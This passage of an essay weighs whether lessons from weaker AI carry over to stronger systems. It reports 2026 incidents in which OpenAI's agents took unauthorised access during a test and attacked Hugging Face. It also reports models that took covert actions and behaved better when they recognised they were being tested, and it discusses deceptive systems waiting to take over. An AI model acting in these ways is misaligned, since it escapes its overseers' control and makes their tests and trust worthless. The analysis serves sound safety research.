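Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asked why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. If there is no such break, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

The invented example is a partial answer, since behaviour can change abruptly without a jump in ability. But p depends on both the system and the rest of the world. If laboratories guard their models better, and cheap AI monitors check what more capable systems write and do, a system could become much more able without becoming more likely to win. Kraus also noted that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose it.

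The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for keeping p low in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Alignment research tries to give powerful systems the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from acquiring so much power.

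"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the way organisations adopt technology will help keep AI safe, because a system has to work reliably in less important jobs before a company lets it make important decisions. In its example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

A deceptive system might pass tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. They can also limit a system's access to what it needs and install automatic cut-offs in case it misbehaves.

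Catastrophic misalignment has been described as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. The asteroid illustrates this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the risk from misalignment is small or that people should wait to act. If measurements could come too late to deflect an asteroid, governments would have to prepare before they knew whether it would hit.

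Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, where governments might give a system power before testing it thoroughly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that they do not intend their account of how people and AI will divide work to apply to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. The essay and the reply are therefore partly describing different systems.

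The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that organisations decide how much access AI gets. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and they did so during a test, which is supposed to reveal bad behaviour before it causes harm.

In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*). Security experts took a similar view in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. But Kapoor and Narayanan did not think companies could simply apply 30-year-old security methods to AI agents. They called the control of agents an unsolved problem and were "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep pace with AI's abilities, given enough investment and the right policies.

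Their optimism had become more conditional. In 2025 they expected market forces, supported by regulation, to be the main thing keeping AI systems under control, because a poorly controlled system would make too many errors to be worth using. A year later they put more weight on making companies liable for what their AI agents do and on setting standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that governments should try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such limits would be costly and hard to enforce, since AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. They prefer "resilience", which means spreading defences across society. In their 2025 essay, they acknowledge that making powerful AI widely available could stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but could also release a system that nobody can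 control.

### Releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI has long argued for gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. In a 2025 statement of its approach to safety, the company said it used to imagine human-level AI arriving at a single moment but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives the public and lawmakers time to adapt.

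Companies earn money by releasing AI, so their support for release is weak evidence that it is safe. But their argument for release is sound for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering people. It doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the public never had access to the prototype behind most of the attack. For a system that could do serious harm before release, the important factors are how much more capable each new model is than the last and how much access it gets during training.

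Since the incidents, developers have talked more about the speed of development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. AI as Normal Technology interprets Amodei's call to mean that work on safety is not keeping up with AI's abilities. OpenAI has admitted that each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about changing conditions. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic think they can continue with better safeguards.

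### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that shows a larger danger in time to act on it. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face attack, according to MINT Research. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that she was not sure there would be another warning as clear, since future agents could better hide what they had done and companies could cover up the problem.

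Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had argued in 2025 that people should not count on such warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

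If a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needs more powerful AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might also argue for a more intelligent system that is harder to trick. Both responses would be reasonable, and acting on either would bring superintelligence closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people can learn from a failure only if they were already close to getting things right. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers could identify probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that AI developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The investigations of 2026 went further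 and linked the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks and to rewards in training, though not to anything inside the model as specific as a damaged wire.

A shock can also produce no response, or one aimed at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Covid-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though researchers could not rule out a laboratory leak. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 support this, since Congress was already considering both bills when the disasters happened.

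Accidents have sometimes changed how a technology developed. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what kind of AI accident might lead to a ban on building more powerful systems. They think it would have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on something developers could easily fix. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely, and one that killed everyone could not lead to a ban.

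Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg fire of 1937, which ended the use of passenger airships, and the nuclear accidents that made it harder to build reactors. But both technologies were already in difficulty. Aeroplanes were overtaking airships, and American power companies had started cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected. Cappelen and colleagues also give counterexamples. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no country has responded by banning cars. AI companies have many paying customers and large investments to protect, so AI looks more like cars than airships in this respect.

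Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a more hopeful comparison, to a program that a student at Cornell University released in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in its code made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. Within weeks, the American government funded a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The essay argues that people should welcome accidents like this one as a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks.

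The Morris worm was a useful warning because later worms spread in similar ways. People prepared for the right kind of problem, although some later worms still did far more damage. People would learn as much from an accident with a weaker AI system only if the greater danger from stronger systems resembled it.

The response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. AI clearly caused the attack, but the damage was small and many experts thought ordinary precautions would have prevented it. It was unlikely to lead to a ban by the criteria of Cappelen and colleagues, and it hasn't. But the pauses in training, the new restrictions and the lawsuit went well beyond the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares say greeted earlier warnings. Most of the changes concern containment, monitoring and disclosure, which would also help with a stronger system unless it could defeat them.

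### Evidence that could change minds

The most direct test would be to apply a repair that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to a much more capable generation and have outsiders measure whether the fault came back. The case for learning from weaker systems would be stronger if repairs usually held for several generations, but if they often failed after small increases in capability, there would be no reason to expect them to hold after a large one.

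The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not establish that lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had tried to train two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the other. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain when a model thought nobody was checking. They also did not test whether the training would work on the models' successors.

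The evidence from OpenAI's attempts to contain its agents is less encouraging. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the earlier breakouts. Saxe was speaking from outside OpenAI. The failed repairs were to the test environment rather than to the models, so they are better evidence about security than about alignment.

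Other observations would also help to separate the two views.

| What to observe | If lessons carry over | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A repair on the next generation | It holds unchanged | The fault returns, perhaps in a new form |
| Behaviour when a system thinks it can't be caught | Much the same as in tests | Worse than in tests |
| Deception as systems improve | Developers catch clumsy attempts and later models make fewer | Attempts become harder to detect |
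| How fast organisations give AI important powers | More slowly than they can test it | Faster than they can test it |

AI as Normal Technology calls it strange that some readers moved towards its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since a single product is little evidence about the long-term course of AI. The same caution applies to people who moved away from that view after the Hugging Face attack.

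Bad results would also be more informative than good ones. If repairs keep failing on systems that can't take over, that is a clear reason to doubt they will work on systems that can. If the repairs keep working, Yudkowsky can reply that a system waiting for its chance to take over would behave the same way. This makes his view hard to refute by watching how AI systems behave. That is a weakness in an argument, but the same difficulty would exist if he were right.

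Researchers might solve this by learning to read a model's internal workings well enough to recognise a plan to wait. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay placed much of their remaining hope in such methods, because the methods could turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one that people discover in time. Researchers could begin by hiding a known aim in a weaker model and asking another team to find it. They would still have to show that a method that works on the weaker model also works on a stronger one.
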